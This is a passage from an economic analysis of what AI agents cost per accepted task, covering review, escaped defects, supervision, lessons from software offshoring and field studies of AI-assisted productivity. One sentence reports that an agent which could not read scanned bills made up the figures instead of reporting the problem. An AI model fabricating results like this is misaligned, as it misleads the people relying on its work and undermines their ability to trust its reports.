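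The formula also applies when using the agent takes longer but produces fewer defects. The agent is then worth using only if a defect costs more than the break-even figure. When the agent is faster and at least as accurate, there is no trade-off, so there is no break-even cost to calculate.

Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same model to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, skips the check and finishes in six. Skipping the check saves 28 minutes but leaves two errors, so it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 14 minutes on average to deal with later. Most wrong figures that reach a client would probably take longer than that, since the apology alone could take that long.

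Lijo defines both halves of the ratio in terms of finished work, so measuring it requires auditing the work as well as timing it. The auditor must not know whether the worker used AI. The audit must also cover work done by hand, because only the extra defects count against the agent.

#### Pricing the defects in the invented example

The same calculation works in dollars. With human review, the agent saves $287 per task ($600 − $313), and 17.4% of its accepted outputs are defective. If the professional's work contained no defects, the break-even cost per defect would be about $1,650 ($287 / 0.174). If 5% of the professional's work were defective, it would be about $2,300.

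If an escaped defect costs $1,200, the price of one working day of the professional's time, escaped defects add an expected 17.4% × $1,200 = $209 to the cost of each accepted output. This raises the total from $313 to $522, which is 87% of the professional's $600 and more than 14 times the original cost per success.

An employer can also use the break-even cost to decide whether to pay for a further check. In the previous section, an AI reviewer working alone brought the cost of an accepted output to $35, with 25% of outputs defective. Adding a person whose misses were unrelated to the AI's raised the cost to $258 and lowered the defective share to 7%. The person adds $223 per accepted output and prevents about 18 escaped defects per hundred accepted outputs, so the human review pays for itself if a defect costs more than about $1,200. If a defect costs only a few hundred dollars, AI review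 alone is cheaper overall.

#### Why the average is hard to estimate

The $1,200 is an average, and a few very expensive defects may account for most of it. Boehm and Basili report that in nine large IBM products, about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime.

Suppose that 99 in 100 escaped defects cost $200 each and the other one costs $100,000. The average is about $1,200. An employer who reviewed 50 escaped defects would have a 60% chance of finding only the $200 kind. In that case, it would estimate the cost of escaped defects at $35 per accepted output instead of $209, and conclude that the agent was much cheaper than the professional.

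Even a long record of good results is therefore weak evidence about the worst outcomes. Sorting tasks by how much damage an error could do takes some judgment but doesn't require knowing the average damage.

### Reverts and maintenance in AI-written code

In software, the easiest sign of an escaped defect to count is a revert, which undoes a change already merged into the shared code. When one firm ordered its developers to double their output with AI, the share of changes they later reverted did not rise (the section "What AI-assisted work has cost in practice" describes the study). Judged by reverts alone, the extra output brought no increase in defects per change, so there is no break-even cost to calculate and any time saved was a gain.

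However, revert rates miss many defects, because developers often fix a bug with another change instead of undoing the first one, and nobody reverts a change whose bug is still undiscovered. Also, if output doubles while the revert rate stays the same, the number of reverts doubles, and so does the work of dealing with them for each person if the same few people handle them all.

Reverts also don't capture code that works but is hard to change. Poor code quality was one of the main reasons the maintainers in METR's study rejected changes that had passed the tests. A firm with less demanding reviewers would merge many of those changes and pay for the extra maintenance later.

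That could matter more than the cost of writing the code. Boehm and Basili assume that development typically makes up 30% of software costs and maintenance 70%. In their model, highly dependable software costs about 50% more per instruction to develop than less dependable software. But it is enough cheaper to maintain that its lifetime cost is about the same, even before counting users' losses from defects.

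With the same split, if agents halved the cost of development, they would save 15% of the lifetime total. A 21% rise in maintenance costs would cancel that saving. Even if agents wrote the code for free, a 43% rise would cancel the saving. But the split dates from 2001, and agents can do maintenance as well as development. If they make it cheaper to find and repair old defects, badly written code will cost less to maintain than it did when people did all the repairs.

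## Specifying and supervising the work: lessons from software outsourcing

The invented agent now costs $522 per accepted task, including its attempts, the reviews and the expected cost of escaped defects. That total assumes the agent gets a complete description of the task for free. Somebody has to work out what the client wants, explain it, answer questions and fit the result into other work. Firms faced these costs when they began sending software work to countries where programmers earned much less than at home, because their own staff still had a lot to do.

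### Transaction costs and the client's extra work

A homeowner who hires a builder pays the builder's fee, but also spends time comparing quotes, agreeing on a plan and checking the work. Economists call the cost of arranging and policing an exchange a transaction cost. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using the market is costly. Oliver Williamson later developed this into a theory of when a firm should buy a service rather than provide it itself.

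Williamson assumes that no contract can cover everything and that some suppliers will exploit the gaps. The risk is greatest when the work requires knowledge useful to only one client, because the supplier is tempted to skimp on learning what it can't reuse elsewhere. The client then has to watch the supplier more closely.

A rival theory, the knowledge-based view of the firm, predicts similar costs even when suppliers are honest, because a supplier may not understand the client's business and explaining it takes up the client's time. An agent might avoid much of the extra cost if most of it came from suppliers putting their own interests first, but not if it came from ignorance of the client's business, which an agent would share.

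Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, tested both theories. They define extra costs as the time, effort and resources that a client spends beyond what it pays the vendor. Once the contract is signed, these costs are of four kinds:

| Extra cost | What the client's staff do |
|---|---|
| Specification and design | Define what the software must do, and sometimes how to build it |
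| Knowledge transfer | Teach the vendor's staff about the business and its existing systems |
| Control | Check that the vendor's methods and output meet the client's aims |
| Coordination | Divide up the work and fit the vendor's part together with the client's |

The reviews in the invented example are a control cost, so the $522 already includes them. It includes nothing for the other three.

A client can reduce some of these costs by taking on more of others. It can teach the vendor enough about the business for the vendor to write the specification, or write instructions so detailed that the vendor doesn't need to understand the business. Both options take up the client's staff time. Someone delegating to an agent has a similar choice between supplying background documents and spelling out each step.

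### Six projects at a German financial firm

Dibbern and colleagues conducted 27 interviews about six projects that a German financial services firm had outsourced to Indian vendors. They chose some projects with high extra costs and some with low, so the sample helps explain why extra costs vary but can't show how common high ones are.

The firm's staff kept no record of the hours they spent helping the vendors. One project manager said nobody looked at the business case again after making it. The researchers therefore had to rate each project's extra costs as low, medium or high from what people told them.

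The researchers rated extra costs as high in two projects. One was a rebuild of the firm's system for current accounts, which had been in use for more than 25 years and contained business rules that even the department responsible no longer knew about. The business case assumed that the vendor would do 60% of the work, but a manager said that it did 30% and the firm's own staff did the rest.

A shift of that size can eliminate much of the expected saving. Suppose the vendor's labour costs a third as much as the client's. The planned split would cost 40 + 60/3 = 60% of the in-house price, a saving of 40%. The actual split would cost 70 + 30/3 = 80%, which halves the saving to 20% even if the total work stays the same.

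The other project with high extra costs was a billing system for corporate customers. Its manager needed three more people to coordinate the vendor's staff, which cost about €600,000. Extra costs were lowest in a project to maintain two payment applications. Most of that project was standard technical work, such as database upgrades, and the vendor's project leader had already worked for the firm. Extra costs were also fairly low for a web portal that required little knowledge of the firm's procedures.

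The results mostly favour the knowledge-based view. The vendors' staff seemed motivated, but their software often fell short because they had misunderstood what the firm needed. The main sign of self-interest was in staffing. Vendors assigned many recent graduates to the projects, and some moved experienced people to other work. In all three maintenance projects, the firm's staff complained that turnover forced them to explain the same things again to newcomers. In the billing project, one key person learned a lot about the system and then left.

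Misunderstandings could also go unnoticed for a long time. In one project, the vendor's staff worked on a document for so long before showing it to anyone that it ended up completely different from what the client wanted. The client then asked to see partial results earlier. On the current-account project, the firm had the vendor's staff explain back what they had just learned, because they rarely said when they hadn't understood. The firm's employees blamed this on Indian working culture. Inexperience could also explain it, and Dibbern and colleagues acknowledge that their German background may have biased the analysis.

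### How far savings fell short

A larger survey suggests that most firms still saved money, though often less than they had hoped. *Uncovering the Hidden Costs of Offshoring* (Larsen, Manning and Pedersen, 2013) analysed 531 cases in which 183 American and European firms had moved services such as IT, call centres and engineering abroad. In about half the cases the work went to outside vendors, and in the rest it went to the firms' own foreign offices.

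For each case, the firm reported its expected and actual savings as percentages of total costs. On average, savings were 6.7 percentage points lower than expected, so a firm that had expected to save 30% would have saved about 23%. Savings did not fall short in 52% of cases, but they fell short by more than 10 points in 21%.

The true average was probably a little smaller, because Larsen and colleagues dropped the few cases in which firms had saved more than expected. But firms reported their original expectations from memory and may have adjusted them to fit what happened. The survey also measures how far savings fell short of expectations rather than the extra costs themselves, so a firm that budgeted correctly for a lot of supervision would show no shortfall.

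The shortfall averaged 7.9 points with outside vendors and 5.3 points with a firm's own foreign offices. Firms had expected to save more with outside vendors, but they saved about the same with both. With outside vendors, shortfalls tended to be larger for services that were complex or closely tied to the client's other work, which fits what Dibbern and colleagues found. But the statistical model explained only a fifth of the variation among the outsourced cases, so a firm that knew these patterns would still have found its own shortfall hard to predict.

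Neither study covers every cost of outsourcing. Larsen and colleagues cite earlier counts of the hidden costs, by Jérôme Barthélemy in 2001 and others, that also included the costs of choosing a vendor and laying off staff.

### Delay when work crosses sites

Supervision can also delay the work. In *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, Herbsleb and Mockus examined software changes made between 1997 and 1999 in two departments of Lucent, a telecommunications company. One department, with sites in Britain, Germany and India, made 2,227 changes, and the other, with sites in the United States and Ireland, made 4,974.

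In the first department, a change took an average of about 5 days when everyone involved worked at the same site and 12.7 days when they worked at different sites. In the second, the averages were 7 and 18 days. Nearly all the sites belonged to Lucent, so disputes with outside vendors can't explain most of the difference.

Distance seems to have slowed the work mainly because changes that crossed sites involved more people. Once Herbsleb and Mockus allowed for the number of people and the size of the change, working across sites had no significant further effect. A survey in the first department suggests why more people got involved. Employees dealt with about 16 colleagues a week at their own site and five elsewhere, and found it harder to work out whom to contact at other sites. Delays in getting information or a decision averaged 0.9 days from their own site and 2.4 days from another.

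Herbsleb and Grinter studied a project in which the hardest part was combining the pieces that different sites had built. They attribute the difficulty largely to the loss of informal conversation between the sites. A change of plan that people discussed over lunch won't appear in the specification of how two pieces should fit together.

### Finding a provider who can do the work

Online marketplaces for freelance software work come closer to how people use agents, because the client and the provider usually never meet. In *Failure Factors of Software Projects at a Global Outsourcing Marketplace*, Jørgensen analysed 785,325 projects from one such marketplace, vWorker. The projects were small, with an average price of $146. He classed 14% of them as failures, meaning that someone cancelled the project after it started or the client rated the work "poor" or worse.

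The best predictor of success was whether the client and provider had worked together before. All else being equal, a previous collaboration cut the odds of failure by 83%. A project with a 20% risk of failure with a new provider would have a risk of roughly 4% with a familiar one. A tenfold increase in price, which Jørgensen used as a measure of project size, doubled the odds of failure.

The client's record mattered almost as much as the provider's. A low rate of past failures on either side roughly halved the odds that a project would fail. This suggests that some clients are much better at specifying work, choosing providers or cooperating with them, although some may have easier projects.

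It made very little difference whether the client and provider were in the same part of the world. Distance probably matters most when the work depends on what other people are doing. Lucent's engineers were all changing the same large systems, while a $146 project is usually a self-contained job, which could explain why the results seem to conflict.

Clients who chose a bid at least 20% below the average had about 20% higher odds of failure than those who paid the average or more. Jørgensen's *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers* also links low prices to failure, using 4.8 million bids from the marketplace. But one of his experiments showed that a low price is a poor guide to any particular provider.

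Jørgensen describes the experiment in *Better Selection of Software Providers Through Trialsourcing*. He paid six providers, all with excellent ratings and relevant experience, to build the same small system. They took between 29 and 527 hours. The fastest was also the cheapest, at $412, and its code had the fewest errors in acceptance testing. The slowest charged $5,177 and delivered code that an outside programmer judged very hard to read. Jørgensen writes that a cautious client would probably have rejected the cheapest bid as too low to be credible.

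He therefore recommends trialsourcing, which means paying several providers for a sample of the work and keeping the best. One telecommunications company did this by giving similar projects to two providers that looked equally good. By the deadline, the worse one had delivered about 70% of what the company had asked for. It cost about 1.5 times as much as the better one, including the company's own time for management, support and review, so it was more than twice as expensive per unit of working software.

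On vWorker, none of the 176 projects that began with a trial failed, whereas about 25 would have failed at the usual rate. Luck can't plausibly explain the difference, but selection might, since clients willing to pay for a trial may also be more careful in other ways. Trials attracted only about two bidders each, compared with ten for ordinary projects. In a later field experiment, Jørgensen and Grov (2021) invited 57 experienced freelancers with good ratings to do a two-hour trial, and 36 completed it.

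### Why offshoring grew anyway

Larsen and colleagues note that many firms moved on from sending standard IT services abroad to sending more complex work, such as product development. If extra costs usually outweighed the savings, firms should have stopped sending work abroad. IT outsourcing as a whole was also growing quickly. DiRomualdo and Gurbaxani's *Strategic Intent for IT Outsourcing* cites a forecast that the global market would grow from $86 billion in 1996 to more than $137 billion by 2001.

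When the wage gap is large, a client can afford a lot of supervision. If a vendor charges $30 an hour for work that would cost $100 in-house, the client can spend up to $70 of its own staff's time on each hour of the vendor's work before it loses money. A client expecting to save 30% or more can easily absorb an average shortfall of 6.7 points.

However, the growth of offshoring is weaker evidence of savings than it seems, because firms also went abroad to find skilled staff and would have accepted smaller savings to get them. Some firms probably didn't know how much they were saving. The German firm didn't record its employees' extra hours, so it could have kept offshoring at a loss without noticing.

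Experience helps, but the evidence is mixed on how much. In the survey by Larsen and colleagues, years of offshoring experience had no significant effect of their own on the shortfall, and only slightly reduced the extra shortfall that came with complexity. Experience with a particular partner seems to matter more. The payment applications were cheap to supervise partly because the vendor's project leader already knew the firm. On vWorker, previous collaboration reduced the risk of failure more than anything else Jørgensen measured.

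Some of that effect must be selection, because clients rehire the providers who did well. Some is probably learning, as the provider finds out what the client means and the client finds out what it has to explain. An employer can select a good agent in the same way, but may benefit much less from learning.

### Which costs shrink with agents

Agents should reduce several of these costs. An employer doesn't have to negotiate a contract for each task or fly anyone to India, and an agent can start work at any hour. The work may also need fewer people. A change that once required a specialist at each of two sites might need only one agent with access to all the code, and in the Lucent data the number of people involved accounted for most of the delay.

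Trials become much cheaper too. Jørgensen paid his six providers a total of $15,499. Running six agents on the invented task would cost $108 for the attempts and $972 for the reviews. One task is not enough to compare agents that succeed on some tasks and fail on others, but 20 tasks would cost only $3,600 per agent, nearly all of it for reviewing. Jørgensen also warns that a vendor can put its best people on the trial and weaker ones on the project. An employer using an agent can avoid this problem by using the same model it tested, at least until the developer replaces it.

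Mistakes in the specification are also cheaper to discover, since another draft costs only $18. With a vendor, finding the same mistake might take weeks, and correcting it might require a change to the contract. The client still has to read the draft, but a quick look may be enough to see that it isn't what they wanted.

### Which costs may grow

Knowledge transfer could cost more with agents. A vendor's employee who stays on a project gradually learns the client's business. An agent starts each task with only its instructions and the files it can open, unless someone has set up a way to carry information over. For the employer, this is like having a new contractor for every task, and the German firm's maintenance teams complained most about turnover.

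Written notes can solve part of this problem, since every later run of the agent can use them. Suppose the professional spends 20 hours, at a cost of $3,000, writing a guide to the client's systems and preferences. If the guide cuts the time needed to brief the agent from 30 minutes to 10, it saves $50 per task and pays for itself after 60 tasks. Recovering the cost would take longer if the business changed and someone had to update the guide. A vendor's staff could use the guide too, but each new person would need time to study it.

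Some knowledge is hard to write down. In one of the German firm's maintenance projects, the manager estimated that 60% of the necessary knowledge was on paper and the rest was in people's heads. Vendors dealt with this by sending staff to work in the client's office. An agent can search thousands of messages in minutes, which the vendors' staff couldn't do, but it can't learn things that nobody has recorded.

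Agents may also hide misunderstandings, as the vendors' inexperienced staff did. In the comparison of agents and freelancers described earlier, the agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up the figures instead of reporting the problem. The German firm's remedies would cost very little with an agent. Someone can ask it to restate the task and list its assumptions before it starts, or to stop after the first few steps. But a person has to read what it writes, and a correct summary of the instructions doesn't guarantee correct work.

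Employers who use agents also lose some of the protection of a vendor's contract. On vWorker, a client didn't have to pay for work that was too poor, and the marketplace settled disputes. An employer who pays for an agent's computing pays for its failures too. Those failures cost $18 each, which matters less than having no one to share the cost of escaped defects. In the invented example, these defects add an expected $209 to each accepted output, so a vendor's contract that covered half of the losses would save the client about $105 per task. A company that sells work done by agents could offer similar terms, but it would have to charge for the risk.

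Vendors also have a reputation to protect. In Jørgensen's data on larger vWorker projects, a provider was 4.4 times as likely to win a project if it had worked for the client before, so doing a job well could bring in more work. An AI developer also wants satisfied customers, but if it has millions of users, it has little reason to care about one badly done report.

Coordination costs depend on how many agents a firm uses. In the invented example, each accepted task requires an average of 113 minutes of reviewing and another 30 minutes of supervision, or 143 minutes in total. One person could therefore see about three tasks through in an eight-hour day, compared with two by hand. Attempts are cheap enough for a firm to run dozens of agents at once, but more agents wouldn't raise that number unless they also reduced the time needed for reviewing or supervision.

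### Half an hour of supervision

At the professional's rate of $150 an hour, half an hour of specifying and supervising costs $75. This raises the full cost per accepted task from $522 to $597, almost the same as the professional's $600. The agent would lose its remaining cost advantage if this work took more than 31 minutes.

The half hour is an assumption, and the outsourcing studies suggest the right figure varies widely with the task. A routine job, like the database upgrades at the German firm, might take five minutes to specify, for a total of about $535. At the other extreme, when the current-account system was rebuilt, the client did 30% of the work on top of the share it had planned for. In a four-hour task, 30% is 72 minutes, which would cost $180 and bring the total to $702.

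The professional also needs instructions. If somebody paid at the same rate spent ten minutes explaining the task, the professional's work would cost $625 in total, and the agent would be $28 cheaper. An employee who has worked with the client for years might need only a sentence of explanation, while a newly hired contractor might need as much as the agent does.

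## What AI-assisted work has cost in practice

The hypothetical agent's total of $597 per accepted task depends on assumed figures for supervision and the cost of a defect. Studies that time a whole job need fewer assumptions, because the measured time includes writing prompts, checking the output and repairing it. Most of these studies cover people working with AI rather than agents working alone, and most are about software.

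### Experienced developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer supplied real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The 246 tasks took about two hours each, and METR paid $150 an hour, the same rate as in the invented example. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025 but are far behind those of late 2026.

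The developers reported all their time on each task, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, that is about 11 of the 119 minutes the task took with AI. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they often spent time testing or editing a suggestion before rejecting it. More than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code.

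The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew well. One developer thought AI had saved three hours on an unfamiliar kind of task, while others said it lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. The Indian vendors' staff had similarly lacked knowledge of the German firm's business. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

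### Several answers from the same trial

Lijo reproduced the 19% figure from METR's published data, then calculated a 24% increase in total hours. The 19% is based on a geometric mean, which describes the typical proportional change per task. If two tasks each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for one and doubles it for the other, the geometric mean is unchanged but total time rises from 2 hours to 2.5. The 24% is therefore the more relevant figure for an employer who pays by the hour.

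Neither figure shows how often AI helped. The developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The upper limit is so high because large delays on a few tasks can outweigh small savings on many. If AI saved 10 minutes on each of eight one-hour tasks and added 100 minutes to each of two others, total time would rise by 20%. An employer who could recognise those two tasks in advance would save 80 minutes by using AI only on the other eight.

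The trial was also small. Lijo used a method designed for small samples and found that the interval for the 19% estimate just includes zero. Developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes per task fixing AI-assisted work after review, compared with 9.7 minutes for work done without AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

### METR's second trial

In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, who used the AI tools of late 2025. The ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but the confidence intervals for both estimates include zero.

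METR considers these results very weak evidence and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some developers also found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

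*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tries to allow for the missing tasks and developers. It starts from an overall speed-up of 6%, which rises to about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI. Even with that speed-up, the work would still take most of the developers' hours. A cost ratio of 6%, like the one in the invented example, would suggest that nearly all of the cost could be saved.

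### What happened to review when a firm doubled its output

The revert figures in the section on rework come from a mid-sized software company that told its developers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of those developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of the changes, mostly through Claude Code, a coding agent that by then could run Claude Opus 4.6.

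The average developer made 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The changes also got larger, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to AI. The rest of the increase happened for all developers at the same time, so they can't tell from the data how much of it was also due to AI.

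The number of changes rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had to handle twice as many. The median reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month throughout the study, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled, so reviewers didn't do twice as much careful reading.

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
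| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total also tripled, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. In the invented example, human review is the largest cost, and this firm avoided much of it by having AI do more of the reviewing. Neither reverts nor bug fixes shortly after a change became more common. The AI reviewers may have caught enough of the defects, the agents may have made few serious ones, or some defects may still be undiscovered.

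AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer.

Computing was a small part of the cost. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure works out to roughly $19 per change, close to the $18 cost of an attempt in the invented example. At $150 an hour, a developer costs about $24,000 a month, so $856 is less than 4% of the labour cost. The developers also worked about one more day a month, which He and colleagues estimate explains at most a fifth of the gain.

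He and colleagues consider this company an unusually favourable case, since it had many new projects and no limits on AI spending. The gain from adopting AI was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. The smaller gain in older repositories fits METR's first trial, whose projects were about ten years old on average.

### Evidence on review from other firms

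Developers elsewhere report similar pressure on reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code. It reports that the volume of AI-written changes can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. The developers also said AI reviewers helped with quality and speed.

The evidence from public code is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

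Data from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, are less reassuring about quality than the flat revert rate. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that Faros found individual gains persisted across a panel of 22,000 developers, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than those gains. Faros has a commercial interest in finding such problems. Its findings and the flat revert rate could both be accurate, though, because many bugs and incidents never lead to a revert.

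### From written code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code reaches users. The study combined public records from the code-sharing site GitHub with Microsoft's data on AI use, covering more than 100,000 developers. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The tools range from the autocomplete of 2022 to the autonomous agents of late 2025.

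The gains shrink at each step from writing code to releasing a finished version. With all the tools combined, output compared with the period before adoption was:

| Measure | Multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The study did not measure working hours. If they stayed the same, labour per commit fell by 64%, but labour per release fell by only 23%.

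Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They use the way the gains shrink to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. An elasticity this far below one means the two are strong complements.

A simplified version of their model shows what this means. Let X be the amount of code, H the human effort at the next stage and Y the finished output, and set all three to 1 before AI. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, which are an assumption made here,

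Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, finished output rises by 21%. With unlimited code, it rises by only 26%. Faster coding soon stops helping unless people also put in more effort at the next stage or AI takes over some of that work.

Part of the shrinkage may have other explanations. Each release may now contain more features, in which case counting releases understates the gain. Extra lines of code may add little to a program. The results also average each developer's percentage change, so people who previously did very little count as much as everyone else. Agents working alongside developers raised commits by 217% among the least active developers and by 62% among the most active.

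The four app marketplaces in the study also show little sign of a large increase in useful software. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The study does not cover software that firms build for their own use, where an extra program could be valuable without public users.

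### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI's figures are closer to the invented example, because they cover tasks that researchers handed to agents during their normal work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often the agents finished without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
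| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid progress. The October success rates also fall more slowly with task length than expected. Agents completed 46% of three-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would predict that they complete about 21% of six-hour tasks, but they completed 35%. This may be because researchers choose long tasks of a kind that suits the agents. Success ranges from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work.

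The agents did not finish the other 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks by themselves, but a researcher may have corrected the agent partway through and still got a good result. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Someone has to notice when an agent needs help, which takes attention even on tasks where it needs none. The number of interventions doesn't show how long people spent monitoring and correcting the agents.

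The September success rates also came from an AI classifier and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. A researcher who relied on the result might apply a stricter standard than the classifier did.

Spending on agents at OpenAI is far higher than at the company He and colleagues studied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, puts the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. The invented professional, at $150 an hour, earns $1,200 in an eight-hour day, half the cost of the median researcher's AI use. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, and its researchers probably cost more than $150 an hour, so the real ratio of AI cost to labor cost is likely to be lower than two to one.

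At $18 per attempt, $2,400 would pay for 133 attempts a day, but a researcher who spent an hour on each could review only about eight. So either the agents' runs are much longer and more expensive than the invented agent's, or people don't closely review most of what the agents produce, or both.

*Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes similar spending at the chipmaker Nvidia, quoting vice president Bryan Catanzaro as saying that computing costs his team far more than its employees do. Teams that develop AI are hardly typical employers, but their bills show that a low price per attempt doesn't guarantee a low total, because cheap attempts encourage people to make more of them.

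### Time and errors outside software

Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, argues that a "verification burden" is offsetting AI's productivity gains (summarised in Wilkins, 2026, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*). Her reasoning is that people can usually tell when a document they are writing is good enough, but someone checking an AI's draft doesn't know whether it contains an error or where to look, so it is harder to know when to stop. This is a plausible reason for reviews to take so long, but it is an argument rather than a measurement. The claim in Wilkins's headline that errors are erasing any productivity gains goes further than controlled studies support.

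Lijo compiled results from several of these studies, most of which used models that are now years out of date:

| Work | Speed with AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Professional writing | 40% less time | Grades 18% higher |
| Consulting tasks that suited GPT-4 | 25% less time | Scores 30–34% higher |
| A consulting task that GPT-4 handled badly | 18–30% less time | 14–25 more wrong answers per 100 |
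| Customer support, less skilled staff | 30% more cases resolved per hour | Higher |
| Customer support, most skilled staff | Little or no gain | Slightly lower |
| Physicians' cases | About two minutes more per case | Reasoning scores 6.5% higher |

The customer-support figures come from ordinary work at a company. AI helped the less skilled staff most, which resembles METR's finding that AI helped developers least on tasks they knew well. Suggested replies are also short, so staff can judge them quickly.

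The consulting task that GPT-4 handled badly shows how errors can cancel out a time saving. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave about 25 more wrong answers per hundred. The saving therefore disappears if each extra wrong answer wastes more than about 47 minutes, which is not much longer than the whole task took without AI.

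None of these figures isolates the time people spent correcting AI output, and field measurements of it are scarce outside software. Surveys, such as the Stanford one Wilkins mentions on "workslop" (low-effort AI output that creates extra work for colleagues), may identify a real problem, but they are a poor substitute for field measurements. METR's developers misjudged AI's effect on their own time by about 40 percentage points, and employees' estimates of the hours they spend correcting AI output could be just as far off.

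### Why the results differ

The software results range from a 19% slowdown to nearly three times as many commits. Much of the gap comes from what each study measured. METR timed tasks that developers had chosen before they knew whether they could use AI. Demirer and colleagues counted output, which can rise when people take on projects they would otherwise have skipped, or when they split the same work into more commits.

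Most of the results fit a pattern in which AI greatly reduces the work of drafting but has a smaller effect on the work of getting the draft into use. The savings tend to be larger when the person knows less about the task, and when the firm accepts less human checking. It is unclear how much the savings would shrink if firms kept their earlier standard of review. The study by He and colleagues measured output and reverts but not review hours, while METR measured hours but did not audit the finished code for defects.

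Findings differ on how much improvements in models have helped. METR's returning developers went from being 19% slower with AI to 18% faster within about a year, although the second figure is very uncertain. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains of early Claude Code users rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI users' lead over non-users did not grow after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5. But only 36 developers there were still working without AI after the last release, and better models may also have helped them indirectly, for example through AI reviewers.

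He and colleagues also found that output kept rising as developers used AI more, which could explain why short trials show smaller gains. But Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement during developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Learning to use AI well may take longer than that, or developers who were already becoming more productive may have used AI more.

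## The full cost of an accepted task, for agents and for people

The hypothetical agent costs $36 per success. This rises to $313 per accepted task with human review, $522 with escaped defects added and $597 with supervision added. All the parameters behind these figures are assumptions, so we should check how the total changes when they vary. We should also check how much the same items add to the professional's $600.

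### The complete sum

Let a be the attempt cost, v the cost of checking one attempt and A the chance that the check accepts it. Let d be the defective share of accepted outputs and L the average cost of an escaped defect. People spend w per accepted task on repairs and u on specifying and supervising. The employer also pays a set-up cost F, which it spreads over n tasks. Then

full cost per accepted task = (a + v) / A + w + dL + u + F/n.

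In the example, w is zero because the employer has the agent retry rejected work instead of repairing it, so the first term includes all the rework. Set-up is also zero, which understates the agent's cost. The theoretical model by Banerjee and colleagues includes a fixed cost for each agent, divided by the number of places where the firm deploys it.

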